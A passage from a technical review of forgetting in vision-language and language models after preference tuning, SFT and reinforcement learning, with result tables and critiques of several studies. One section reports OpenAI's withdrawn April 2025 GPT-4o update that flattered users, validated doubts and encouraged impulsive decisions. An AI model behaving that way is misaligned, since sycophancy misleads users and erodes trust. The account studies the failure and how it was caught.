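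Luo and colleagues also tested abilities outside the training sequence, using 11 scores from established benchmarks. After training with their method, Continual Policy Optimization, the average rose from 59.5 to 64.3, but the score on RealWorldQA, which tests spatial understanding of real scenes, fell from 68.2 to 49.4. An average over untrained tasks can therefore rise despite a severe loss on one of them.

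A model can also score well on forgetting by learning little. In one *SEFE* experiment, Chen and colleagues rewrote part of the training data into other question formats. Rewriting 80% of the data instead of 20% improved backward transfer from −20.3 to −17.1. But the final average fell from 47.9 to 46.9, because the average just after training had dropped from 68.1 to 63.9.

### Counting individual items

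Each cell of the table is an average, so gains on some items can offset losses on others. Suppose an update corrects 80 wrong answers on a 1,000-item test but introduces 60 new errors. Accuracy rises by 2 percentage points, but the negative flip rate is 6%.

To check whether the 2-point gain could be chance, researchers can use a paired test such as McNemar's, which considers only the 140 items that changed. If the update had no net effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, as with a coin toss. The test statistic is

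$$z=\frac{80-60}{\sqrt{80+60}}\approx1.69$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. An exact calculation gives about 0.11, so the gain is weak evidence of a real improvement. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would be less sensitive still. With accuracies of 70% and 72%, it would give a p-value of about 0.32.

The paired test detects only a net change. If an update fixed 200 of 1,000 items and broke 200 others, the p-value would be 1 even though 40% of the results had changed. The number of negative flips (items the update broke) is therefore worth reporting alongside the test.

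When a model is updated several times, the number of negative flips depends on which versions are compared. An item that goes from right to wrong after the first update and back to right after the second counts as a negative flip between neighbouring versions, but not between the first version and the last. Comparing neighbouring versions reflects what people who use every version experience, while comparing the first with the last better measures the overall loss.

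Some flips would happen even without an update. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so the same model can answer a question differently on two runs. If it has an even chance of getting an item right, it will be right on the first run and wrong on the second a quarter of the time. Running the old model twice and counting the flips gives a baseline for this noise.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

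Harmon and colleagues, who studied text-only models, estimate how many of the lost items on a multiple-choice test had been lucky guesses. They assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of $k$ options with equal probability. A model with accuracy $a$ therefore gets a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the items right by luck. A model with 80% accuracy on four-option questions would know 73.3% of the answers and guess another 6.7% correctly.

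To estimate how many lucky guesses become errors, they multiply that share by the error rate after training:

$$F_{\mathrm{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\mathrm{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\mathrm{post}})$$

They subtract this from the observed share of lost items and set any negative result to zero. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and 10% of items are lost, the correction is 0.067 × 0.30 = 2%, which leaves 8%. Their worked example gives about 6%, which does not follow from the formula. The correction for newly right items is the same size, so the net change stays at ten points unless one of the results is set to zero.

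The correction is probably too small. It assumes that items the model guessed before training are no harder than the rest of the test afterwards, but a model usually still doesn't know most of the answers it had to guess. If an update doesn't change what the model knows, and it guesses on the same 26.7% of items both times, a lucky guess becomes an error on 0.267 × ¼ × ¾ = 5% of items. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, leaving 3.7% as apparent forgetting. Small corrected values are therefore weak evidence of lost knowledge.

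Harmon and colleagues also calculate the most a model could forget, which is the share of questions it originally answered correctly without guessing. On four-option questions, this maximum is 73% for a model with 80% accuracy, but only 20% for one with 40% accuracy. Forgetting a tenth of all questions would be about a seventh of the maximum for the first model and half for the second.

A comparison of Qwen2.5 with its programming version, Qwen2.5-Coder, shows why counting flips on individual items is useful. At 7 billion parameters, the drop in average accuracy suggested little forgetting, but the item counts revealed a moderate amount. Qwen2.5-Coder was produced by further pretraining on code, so the result doesn't show how many flips preference tuning causes.

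### Lost ability or changed format

An item count shows which answers became wrong but not why. A VLM that has just been trained on descriptions might answer a multiple-choice question with "A steel kettle stands beside two mugs" instead of "B", the letter for "kettle". Exact-match scoring would count this as a lost item.

The easiest check is to rescore the stored answers from both the old and new models more leniently. Chen and colleagues score answers by exact match and also have a language model, Qwen1.5-32B, judge whether the content is correct. The judge would accept a correct answer that fails exact match because of its wording. It can't help when the reply contains no answer to judge, as when a model responds to a science question with bounding-box coordinates.

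Changing the prompt is another check. When Harmon and colleagues gave models trained on code an ordinary chat prompt, the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal, largely because they put their answers inside program code. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt greatly reduced the apparent loss. Some of the models trained to reason about code had a narrower problem. When the options in a multiple-choice question were numbers, they answered with the number instead of the option's letter.

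Worked examples show the model the answer format a test requires without changing its weights. They can also help with the task itself, so a recovered score doesn't prove that format alone caused the loss. They don't suit tests of truthfulness or safety, which measure what a model does by default, so Harmon and colleagues left such tests out of their comparisons with base models.

If the score stays low under every prompt, researchers can briefly retrain the model on a few examples from the old task. Fast recovery suggests that most of the ability was still there. Retraining can also teach the ability anew, so a control model that never had it should get the same examples, and the updated model should recover much faster than the control learns. Chen and colleagues relate their work to an earlier account of "spurious forgetting", in which the knowledge survives and is recoverable. They use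 their own term, "superficial forgetting", without claiming to know whether the knowledge is still there.

*SEFE* studies question format by changing the training data. LLaVA-1.5 learns eight tasks in turn through supervised training, and each task normally uses one question format. *SEFE* rewrites 20% of each task's examples, split equally among four other formats, without changing the total number of examples. For instance, a short-answer question could become a yes/no question about a proposed answer, or a multiple-choice question with three wrong options written by another VLM.

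| Final accuracy after full fine-tuning, % | Original formats | Mixed formats |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (trained 1st) | 3.0 | 74.5 |
| TextVQA (2nd) | 36.4 | 50.1 |
| ImageNet (3rd) | 52.4 | 65.4 |
| GQA (4th) | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| VizWiz (5th) | 33.9 | 45.5 |
| Locating objects (6th) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VQAv2 (7th) | 61.7 | 64.4 |
| OCR-VQA (8th) | 50.0 | 68.5 |
| Backward transfer, points | −30.4 | −15.4 |

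Mixing the formats halved the measured forgetting, and ScienceQA accounts for more than half of the improvement. The drop is strong evidence that format caused much of the original loss, but it does not measure how much the first model had retained, because the two columns come from separately trained models. Chen and colleagues suggest that mixed formats may also reduce real forgetting slightly, by making the tasks more alike so that the weights need to change less.

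The OCR-VQA result suggests that the new data also changes how well the model learns. OCR-VQA was the last task, so the model had no opportunity to forget it, but its score still rose by 18.5 points. With LoRA, mixing the formats lowered the same score from 64.3 to 47.8.

Format probably did not account for all of the remaining loss. In the LoRA experiments, training on mixed formats improved backward transfer from −28.6 to −20.3. Chen and colleagues then added a penalty on changing the 2% of weight-update entries that had been largest in earlier tasks, which improved it to −10.5. In one example, a model asked to locate an object first replied with a word. After training on mixed formats, it gave a box with an overlap of 0.49 with the correct one, and adding the penalty raised the overlap to 0.90. A test that requires an overlap of 0.5 would fail both of the first two answers, although the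 second is close to passing.

The same checks would help explain the regressions after DPO. Rescoring LLaVA-1.5-7B's stored GQA answers leniently would take little work and would show how much of its 16.7-point loss after plain DPO comes from longer replies. A loss caused entirely by format can still be serious, for example when other software has to read the model's answer.

### Familiar tests and altered ones

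A model can keep its score on the exact test it trained for while losing the ability to handle small variations. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) found a large gap of this kind in Pi0, a robot-control model that joins a VLM to a component that produces movements. Pi0 learned by imitating demonstrations, not from preferences, and after the first task, half of each training batch consisted of stored examples from earlier tasks (replay).

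Pi0 learned four suites of ten simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Ruiz and colleagues tested it on the original scenes and on versions with a single change: different lighting, background, camera position, object layout, robot starting position or instruction wording, or added sensor noise.

Their forgetting score takes a task's success rate just after training on it and averages the drop from that level over all later checkpoints. Positive values mean forgetting. In the invented table above, task 1 dropped by 5 and then 9 points, an average of 7, and task 2 dropped by 6. Counting task 3 as zero, the average across the three tasks would be 4.3 points.

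| Task suite | Success just after training: original scenes | Success just after training: altered scenes | Forgetting: original scenes | Forgetting: altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Object | 0.91 | 0.64 | −0.01 | 0.48 |
| Goal | 0.72 | 0.47 | −0.02 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0.16 |

On the original scenes, the model forgot almost nothing, and it improved slightly on three suites. On the altered scenes, it lost at least three quarters of the success rate it had just after training on a task. This happened in every suite, often after only one or two further tasks. LIBERO-10 has the lowest forgetting score on altered scenes only because the model's success rate there started at 0.18, and it lost 0.16 of that.

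Replay could explain the pattern, since the stored examples all came from the original scenes and would protect performance only on those scenes. Ruiz and colleagues did not run the sequence without replay, so this explanation is untested. They also used only one model and one random seed, and a few of the altered tests contained only four scenes.

The model may not have lost the information it needed. Ruiz and colleagues trained simple linear predictors to read the object's position from the model's internal vectors. Predictors trained on original scenes usually failed on altered ones, but predictors trained on altered scenes recovered much of the information. The vectors still encoded the position, but apparently in a different way than for the original scenes. This resembles the format problem, but the mismatch is inside the network, so lenient scoring can't reveal it.

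A VLM version of this test would either change the photograph's lighting or crop and keep the question, or reword the question. The accuracy table would then have a second column beside each existing one for accuracy on the altered items, and the starting row would include these scores too.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Even a complete table covers only the behaviours someone chose to test. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

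OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. OpenAI tested the update on mathematics, coding and chat, ran safety evaluations, had staff try the model by hand, and ran a trial with a small share of users. The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched the update.

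The training used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, not DPO. One new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable answers. The user trial also relied partly on these ratings, so it was poorly suited to catching a fault they may have encouraged. A VLM developer runs a similar risk by tuning on GPT-4V's preferences and then using GPT-4V as the judge.

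OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, may have caused the problem in combination. Testing each change separately against the old model would not reveal such an effect, so the combined model needs its own row in the table. The account is OpenAI's own and gives no scores, so outsiders cannot check how much each change contributed.

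The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over problems such as hallucination or unreliability, even when user trials look good.

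## What happens over a sequence of updates

Developers often tune a model on preferences more than once, starting each round from the model that the previous round produced. They might train against hallucination in one round and for instruction following in another. The most direct evidence on how a later round affects the results of an earlier one comes from a text-only model.

### Two rounds of DPO in a language model

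In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO with LoRA to tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one preference and then on another. They tested four pairs of preferences, each in both orders.

The two preferences in HH-RLHF are for helpful answers and for harmless ones, and they use almost entirely different prompts. PKU-SafeRLHF has the same two goals, but many of its harmlessness pairs are easy to learn because they compare a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer. HelpSteer2 has preferences for more detail and for coherence. UltraFeedback has preferences for following instructions and for honesty, and the same answers tend to do well on both.

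After each round, Bhandari and colleagues scored held-out pairs for both preferences. For each pair, they measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers and compared it with the gap in the original model. Accuracy here is the share of pairs whose gap had widened, so the original model scores 50% by definition.

| Order of training | Earlier preference: after round 1 → after round 2 | Later preference: after round 1 → after round 2 |
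|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 67.0 → 61.4 | 38.1 → 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 66.1 → 55.4 | 41.1 → 59.7 |
| HelpSteer2: detail, then coherence | 86.1 → 80.1 | 51.2 → 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then detail | 66.0 → 57.0 | 45.3 → 83.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 95.6 → 95.9 | 51.4 → 58.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 67.3 → 57.4 | 73.5 → 95.4 |
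| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 85.1 → 87.8 | 84.3 → 86.0 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 82.4 → 84.1 | 85.8 → 87.9 |

The earlier preference weakened in five of the eight runs, by 6 to 11 points, but stayed above the original model's 50%. The strong harmlessness preference in PKU-SafeRLHF did not weaken after a round of helpfulness training. Both UltraFeedback preferences grew stronger, as expected, because training on either one had already taught the model most of the other.

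The largest single loss occurred in a first round, when training on harmlessness in HH-RLHF lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 50% to 38.1%. The model had not yet seen any helpfulness pairs, and the second round reversed the loss.

For each preference, the final results from the two training orders were also within four points of each other. For example, harmlessness in HH-RLHF finished at 61.4% when it came first and 59.7% when it came second. The apparent forgetting could therefore be largely a compromise between two preferences that one model cannot fully satisfy. Training on both sets at once would test this, because a compromise would appear there too.

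Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how the two objectives relate, how strong their signals are and which comes first. However, the four settings also differ in how much training they used. A round on UltraFeedback took 875 steps, one on HH-RLHF about 281 and one on HelpSteer2 58 to 69. All runs used a single random seed.

### Changes in individual pairs

Bhandari and colleagues also followed each pair from one round to the next, measuring the gap between its two answers' log-probabilities after dividing each by the answer's length. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training in HH-RLHF, the gap narrowed for about 61% of the helpfulness pairs. It narrowed most in the quarter of pairs that the model had separated best, and did not change on average in the quarter it had separated worst. In UltraFeedback, the gap widened for about 80% of pairs, and it widened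 most in the best-separated quarter.

Whether there was any loss sometimes depends on the measure. When training on coherence followed training on detail in HelpSteer2, the average gap in total log-probability between chosen and rejected answers shrank, but the average gap per token grew, and 61% of pairs improved on the per-token measure. Answers chosen for their detail are probably longer than the rejected ones, so dividing by length matters a great deal in this dataset.

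In PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness accuracy fell by ten points after harmlessness training, but the average margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23, so large gains on some pairs must have outweighed losses on others. The per-token measure improved for 51% of the pairs. Bhandari and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy as the clearer sign of damage.

### What resetting the reference does

Each round used the model from the start of that round as its reference, which is common in practice. An answer's log-ratio against the original model is then the sum of its log-ratios from the separate rounds:

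$$\log\frac{\pi_2(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=\log\frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\log\frac{\pi_2(y)}{\pi_1(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the models after one and two rounds. The second round's loss contains only the last term. Every log-ratio starts the second round at zero, no matter how far the first round moved the model.

This restart can explain why the margins in UltraFeedback nearly doubled. After training on instruction following, the average scaled margin on honesty pairs was already 7.5. With the original model as the reference, a pair with that margin would have a gradient weight of about 0.0006, so it would have little effect on training. With the new reference, its weight is 0.5 again. The honesty round raised the average margin to 13.6 but accuracy by only 1.7 points, so most of the increase in margin did little to improve the ranking. The round also moved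 the model further from where it began, and nothing in the loss limits that distance over many rounds.

### Whether the two objectives pull against each other

Bhandari and colleagues tested whether opposed gradients caused the losses. During the second round, they compared the current gradient with the gradient of the earlier preference on a fixed batch. The two were nearly perpendicular in all eight runs, with average cosines between −0.007 and +0.028, and the researchers conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause.

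This evidence is weaker than it seems. In UltraFeedback, the second round greatly strengthened the earlier preference, so the two gradients should have been aligned, yet the cosines between them were +0.004 and −0.001. A measurement that misses such a large benefit could also miss a conflict. Each run also provided only five to eight points.

The second round reportedly moved the LoRA weights perpendicular to the adapter from the first round, but most of that adapter probably consists of random starting values. LoRA normally starts with one of its two matrices at random values and the other at zero. For the 224 weight matrices adapted here at rank 32, those random values alone would have a combined length of about 48.9, and the reported adapter lengths after the first round range from 48.8 to 49.4. Almost any update would be perpendicular to a vector of random numbers, so this result is little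 evidence about interference.

The study scored prepared answers rather than ones the model wrote. It also tested only the two preferences in each run, so it cannot show how repeated DPO affects arithmetic, general knowledge or, in a VLM, chart reading.

### Repeated rounds on vision-language models

No study seems to have tuned a VLM on several different preferences in turn and tested untargeted tasks after every round. The closest work, *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (2024), trains LLaVA-1.5 repeatedly toward a single goal. In each round, the model generates its own preference data, scores it with a reward that takes the image into account, and trains on it. Over successive rounds, average scores on general and hallucination benchmarks rose by about 7.6% for the 7B model and 5.3% for the 13B model.

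*Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel of Peers* (2025) reports scores for several VLMs that improve through feedback from one another. The models are scored after each round on 15 benchmarks, including tests of charts, text in images and general knowledge. The paper describes consistent gains on all of them, with the average levelling off after the third round.

These results suggest that repeated rounds need not degrade a model's other abilities. Both methods generate new data from the current models in every round, which may help, since fresh on-policy answers reduced forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Training on a series of stored datasets lacks this advantage. The base model also matters, because LLaVA-1.5 is weak enough that many kinds of further training could improve it.

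Even the targeted behaviour can get worse with further rounds of tuning. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) repeatedly tuned text-only models, using the reward implied by an earlier DPO round to label new preference pairs. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell in the third iteration, both for this method and for one in which the language model judged its own answers. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts in each iteration contributed to the fall, but does not test this.

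*φ-DPO* (2026) uses a DPO-style loss to limit forgetting in continual learning, where a multimodal model trains on a series of datasets. Its reward represents how well the model retains old tasks and adapts to new ones. Because the loss is meant to reduce forgetting from other training, the results do not measure the harm that repeated preference tuning causes.

### Seven established datasets

Experiments with longer sequences of updates on VLMs use supervised training and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Lai and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven question-answering datasets in turn: ScienceQA, TextVQA, VizWiz, GQA, Geometry3K, PathVQA and Super-CLEVR. They compared SFT with GRPO and two related algorithms, RLOO and ReMax. RLOO compares each sampled answer's reward with the average reward of the other sampled answers. ReMax compares the reward of a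 single sampled answer with that of the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Before | SFT in sequence | SFT on all seven at once | GRPO | RLOO | ReMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final average over the seven tasks | 49.5 | 54.0 | 62.9 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 53.9 |
| Forgetting measure, points | – | −10.4 | – | −2.3 | −2.1 | −3.8 |
| MMMU, with reasoning prompts | 52.1 | 40.1 | 47.8 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 48.7 |
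| MMLU-Pro, with reasoning prompts | 47.5 | 30.6 | 33.2 | 48.3 | 45.1 | 35.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, direct answers | 40.0 | 30.1 | 32.9 | 42.2 | 39.7 | 41.0 |

The model forgot far more with SFT than with GRPO, and SFT also damaged abilities that no dataset targeted. Its MMMU score fell by 12 points after SFT and rose by 2.1 after GRPO. On ScienceQA, the first task, the model reached 95.2% with SFT but ended at 76.1%, below the 90.5% it scored before any training. With GRPO, it ended at 93.0%.

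Training in sequence accounts for only part of the damage from SFT. The MMLU-Pro score fell by 16.9 points after training on the seven datasets in sequence and by 14.3 after training on all of them at once. The difference was much larger on MMMU, where the score fell by 12.0 points in sequence and 4.3 at once. Geometry3K fell from 37.7% to about 20% under both kinds of SFT, probably because the model learned to give short answers to problems that need several steps.

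ReMax is an exception to the claim that reinforcement learning protects a model. Its final average on the trained tasks was no better than SFT's, and it lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro with reasoning prompts. Its score rose by a point with direct answers, so the model seems to have kept its knowledge but become worse at reasoning to an answer. It also learned less. The average of each task's best score, calculated by subtracting the forgetting measure from the final average, is 57.7 for ReMax, 62.3 for GRPO and 64.4 for SFT.

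Some of GRPO's advantage may come from its lower learning rate. Lai and colleagues used a rate of 0.00001 for SFT and a tenth of that for all the reinforcement learning methods. A low learning rate alone can prevent some forgetting in supervised training, as described earlier. Comparing the methods at several learning rates, with scores on the new tasks matched, would separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the algorithm.

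The pattern held in other settings. On three of the datasets, Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 0.4 points to forgetting with GRPO and 4.4 with SFT, while Qwen3-VL-8B lost 0.2 with GRPO and 7.1 with SFT. Forgetting with GRPO stayed below half a point when the order of the three tasks was reversed. A text-only model trained on school mathematics and medical examination questions lost about 9 to 10 points with SFT and between 1 and 2 with GRPO.

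### Five recent reasoning tasks

Luo and colleagues argue that such sequences make forgetting look milder than it is, because the datasets are old and the model may already have been trained on similar data. Their benchmark, MRCL, uses five datasets released between May and October 2025. The tasks involve, in order, medical images, finding the shortest path on a map, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts.

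Qwen3-VL-4B was trained with SFT, with GRPO and with group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that weights and limits updates per answer instead of per token. The GRPO and GSPO runs had no KL penalty. The last row of the table gives the average of the 11 external benchmark scores.

| Qwen3-VL-4B, % | SFT | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks, before training | 34.7 | 34.5 | 34.5 |
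| Five tasks, just after training on each | 62.8 | 59.3 | 70.1 |
| Five tasks, at the end | 40.3 | 48.5 | 55.9 |
| Path-finding, just after training → at the end | 72.8 → 5.7 | 46.1 → 15.3 | 85.9 → 43.2 |
| Average of 11 external scores (59.5 before) | 44.9 | 53.1 | 50.9 |

Every method lost a large part of what it had learned. GSPO lost 14.1 points on average and GRPO 10.9, though both ended higher than SFT. Luo and colleagues tested SFT with direct prompts and reinforcement learning with reasoning prompts, so the starting averages differ slightly, and the comparison between the two kinds of training also reflects the difference in prompts.

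Path-finding accounts for well over half of the total drop under each method. Without it, the average drop over the other four tasks is 11.3 points for SFT, 5.9 for GRPO and 7.0 for GSPO. A route counts as correct only if every step is right, so a modest loss of skill can cause a large drop in the score. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes 60% of ten-step routes, but at 85% per step it completes only 20%. The test set also contains routes of up to 15 steps, while the training routes stop at ten.

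The timing of the loss differed between GRPO and GSPO. Under GRPO, the path-finding score fell from 46.1% to 11.0% during the next task, geometry, and then barely changed. Under GSPO, it fell in two stages, to 59.6% after geometry and 39.9% after the jigsaw puzzles.

Larger models also showed forgetting. The average for Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 66.1% to 56.6% with GRPO, from 69.4% to 55.6% with GSPO, and from 62.6% to 42.6% with SFT.

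All three methods still finished above the starting model on average across the five trained tasks, but each lowered the 4B model's average score on the external benchmarks, which no update targeted. GRPO raised the score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, from 56.9 to 65.1, but lowered it from 51.2 to 39.7 on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, and from 68.2 to 47.6 on RealWorldQA. The score on descriptive questions about scientific charts fell from 71.6 to 53.7, even though the last training task was also about charts.

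Some of these external scores probably reflect answer format. Before training, the 8B model scored 76.7 on POPE, while the 4B model scored 87.2 and the 2B model 85.6. A larger model of the same family is unlikely to be so much worse at recognising objects. If formatting lowered some scores before training, it could also have lowered some later ones.

### Why the two studies disagree

The contrast is smaller relative to how much each model learned, because a model that gains 25 points on a task has more to lose than one that gains 13. The table below shows how much of the average gain over the starting model remained at the end of each sequence.

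| Sequence and training | Gain at its highest, points | Gain at the end, points | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues: SFT | 14.9 | 4.5 | 30% |
| Lai and colleagues: GRPO with KL penalty | 12.8 | 10.5 | 82% |
| Luo and colleagues: SFT | 28.0 | 5.6 | 20% |
| Luo and colleagues: GRPO with KL penalty | 24.2 | 17.7 | 73% |
| Luo and colleagues: GRPO without KL penalty | 24.9 | 14.0 | 56% |
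| Luo and colleagues: GSPO without KL penalty | 35.6 | 21.5 | 60% |

With a KL penalty, GRPO kept 82% of its gain in one study and 73% in the other. The two studies' results are therefore more similar than their titles suggest. In both, reinforcement learning kept a much larger share of its gain than SFT did, but still lost some of it.

Training settings could account for much of the remaining difference. Lai and colleagues included the penalty in their main GRPO run, while Luo and colleagues left it out and used a learning rate five times as high. These choices may matter even more for the external benchmarks. The external GRPO results from Luo and colleagues come from the run without the penalty, and when Lai and colleagues removed it, POPE accuracy with reasoning prompts fell by 12 points.

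The choice of model does not explain the disagreement, because both groups trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO. Forgetting was 0.2 points on the three older datasets and 9.5 points on the five recent tasks.

Familiarity with the data is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is indirect. Luo and colleagues measured the probability that Qwen3-VL-4B assigned to correct answers before further training, and it was generally lower on their tasks than on the older datasets. A low probability may mean that the model has not seen similar data or that the questions are hard. A long sequence of directions, for example, is hard for any model to predict. Path-finding is unfamiliar, difficult and strictly scored, and any of these factors could explain its large drop in performance.

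The recent tasks also differ more from each other. Most of the older datasets use a word, a phrase or a letter as the answer to a question about a picture, while the answers in MRCL include option letters, routes, formulas and numbers. To separate the effect of familiarity from that of differences between tasks, researchers could train one model with fixed settings on old but dissimilar datasets, and again on recent but similar ones.

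### From new domains to new abilities

A third sequence nearly holds the settings fixed. In *Taming the Implicit*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on eight tasks with 10,000 examples each. For reinforcement learning, they used the same learning rate and KL coefficient as Lai and colleagues. The first five tasks are subject domains (satellite images, medicine, driving, science and finance), and the last three are abilities (reading text, mathematics and logic, and operating a graphical interface).

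| Average forgetting after training on | Medicine | Driving | Science | Finance | Reading text | Mathematics and logic | Graphical interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −0.6 | −4.1 | −2.2 | −10.1 | −9.1 | −39.4 | −10.5 |
| ReMax | −0.3 | −5.6 | −4.2 | −2.9 | −9.4 | −11.7 | −12.7 |
| GRPO | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.7 | −5.8 | −6.0 |
| RLOO | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −3.5 | −6.5 |

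Models trained with GRPO and RLOO forgot almost nothing while the subject of the tasks changed, then lost about six points once training moved on to new abilities. This suggests that low forgetting on similar tasks does not guarantee low forgetting on different ones. But Liu and colleagues tested only one order, with the ability tasks last. A run that started with the ability tasks would show whether the drop came from the kind of task or its place in the sequence.

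ReMax again did worse than the other two and ended with more forgetting than SFT. Its weakness has appeared in two studies, so a claim about reinforcement learning as a whole is too broad.

In the SFT row, average forgetting reached 39.4 points after mathematics and fell to 10.5 after the final task, without any rehearsal of the old tasks. Most of the loss after mathematics therefore cannot have been permanent. A change in answer format is a likely cause, since the final task could have moved the model back towards formats that the older tests accept. Testing only after the final task would have missed the much larger loss after mathematics.

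SFT also finished with a higher average accuracy (60.1%) than GRPO (54.7%) or RLOO (56.1%). It forgot more than the other two, but it had scored higher just after training on each task, at 70.7% compared with 60.4% for GRPO and 61.2% for RLOO. A developer who needs the best final score on the trained tasks might reasonably choose SFT even though it forgets more.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the distance between tasks predicts forgetting. They represented each task by the average internal vector of 500 examples in an untrained model. At each stage, they measured how much performance dropped on the earlier task farthest from the current one. Distance and the size of the drop had a correlation of 0.78 across seven stages. Nearly all of that correlation comes from one stage, in which training on mathematics badly damaged performance on satellite images. Without that stage, the correlation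 is 0.18, indistinguishable from zero. Distance may help to spot an extreme case, but these data do not support a general rule.

Changes in how gradient sizes were distributed across layers were no better a guide to forgetting. The distribution shifted most between mathematics and the graphical interface, yet GRPO's average forgetting grew by only 0.2 points there.

The same paper proposes Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), which changes RLOO in two ways. It shrinks the update for a prompt when the sampled answers receive very different rewards or when the model's token probabilities change easily, and it draws most of each batch from prompts with a low estimated risk. Compared with RLOO, RAPO reduced final forgetting from 6.5 to 1.3 points and raised the final average from 56.1% to 59.4%. The average just after training on each task was about a point lower, so RAPO only slightly reduced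 learning on new tasks. These results come from a single model and task order.

### Applying the results to preference tuning

In the sequences on VLMs, the losses from one update can depend on the updates that follow. That should hold for DPO too, but the size of the losses is much less likely to carry over. DPO may cause more forgetting than GRPO over a sequence because it trains on stored answers. It could also cause less forgetting than SFT because it tends to use low learning rates and short runs.

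Preferences can also conflict in a way that the tasks in these sequences do not. Learning to read charts does not logically require a model to get worse at geometry, but helpfulness and harmlessness did conflict in HH-RLHF. Preferences against hallucination may conflict in the same way with preferences for detailed answers. Even two hallucination datasets can conflict. The chosen answer is usually the longer one in RLHF-V but not in POVID, so a round of training on one could undo a habit learned from the other.

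A direct test would tune one copy of a VLM on hallucination pairs and then on pairs that reward detailed, helpful answers, and a second copy in the opposite order. After each round, researchers would test both preferences along with GQA, chart reading and text-only questions, and compare the scores with the original model's. A third copy trained on both sets together would show how much of any loss comes from the order and how much from conflict between the two preferences. Running each sequence twice, once with the original model as the reference throughout and once with a new reference in each round, would show whether resetting the reference lets losses build up.

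## Training choices that reduce the losses, and their costs

Smaller training steps should reduce regressions caused by moving shared weights too far, and putting back some data from the old tasks should help with regressions caused by leaving it out. Trying each remedy therefore also tests its proposed cause, though most of these tests on VLMs use supervised training rather than preference fine-tuning.

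### Learning rate and number of steps

In *Fine-Tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on ImageNet photographs, always with the question "What is the class of this image?" and four answer options. They then tested the model on four combinations of images and questions.

| | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar question | ImageNet, ImageNetV2 | Flowers, cars and other objects |
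| Unfamiliar questions | ImageWikiQA, which asks for facts about the object shown, such as a species' habitat | MMMU, VMCBench |

Every test was multiple choice, like the training data, so a change of answer format should explain little of any loss.

| Part trained and learning rate | ImageNet accuracy, % (80.1 before) | Change: familiar question, unfamiliar images | Change: both unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
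| Language model, 0.00001 | 91.6 | −16.6 | −33.6 |
| Language model, 0.000001 | 91.4 | +1.1 | −1.5 |
| Language model with LoRA, 0.0001 | 91.1 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Image encoder, 0.00001 | 91.1 | −9.9 | −2.8 |
| Image encoder, 0.000001 | 91.0 | −1.4 | +0.5 |
| Projector, 0.00001 | 89.7 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

A learning rate ten times lower removed nearly all of the 33.6-point loss but reduced the score on the target task by 0.2 points. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model used in many of the DPO experiments, did slightly worse at the low rate, losing 3.7 points when both images and questions were unfamiliar.

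The study probably mislabels the middle column of changes as unfamiliar questions on familiar images. The +1.1 matches a rise from 86.8 to 87.9 that the study reports elsewhere for the familiar question on unfamiliar images. According to the text, the ImageWikiQA score fell from 53.4% to 43.0%, even at the low learning rate.

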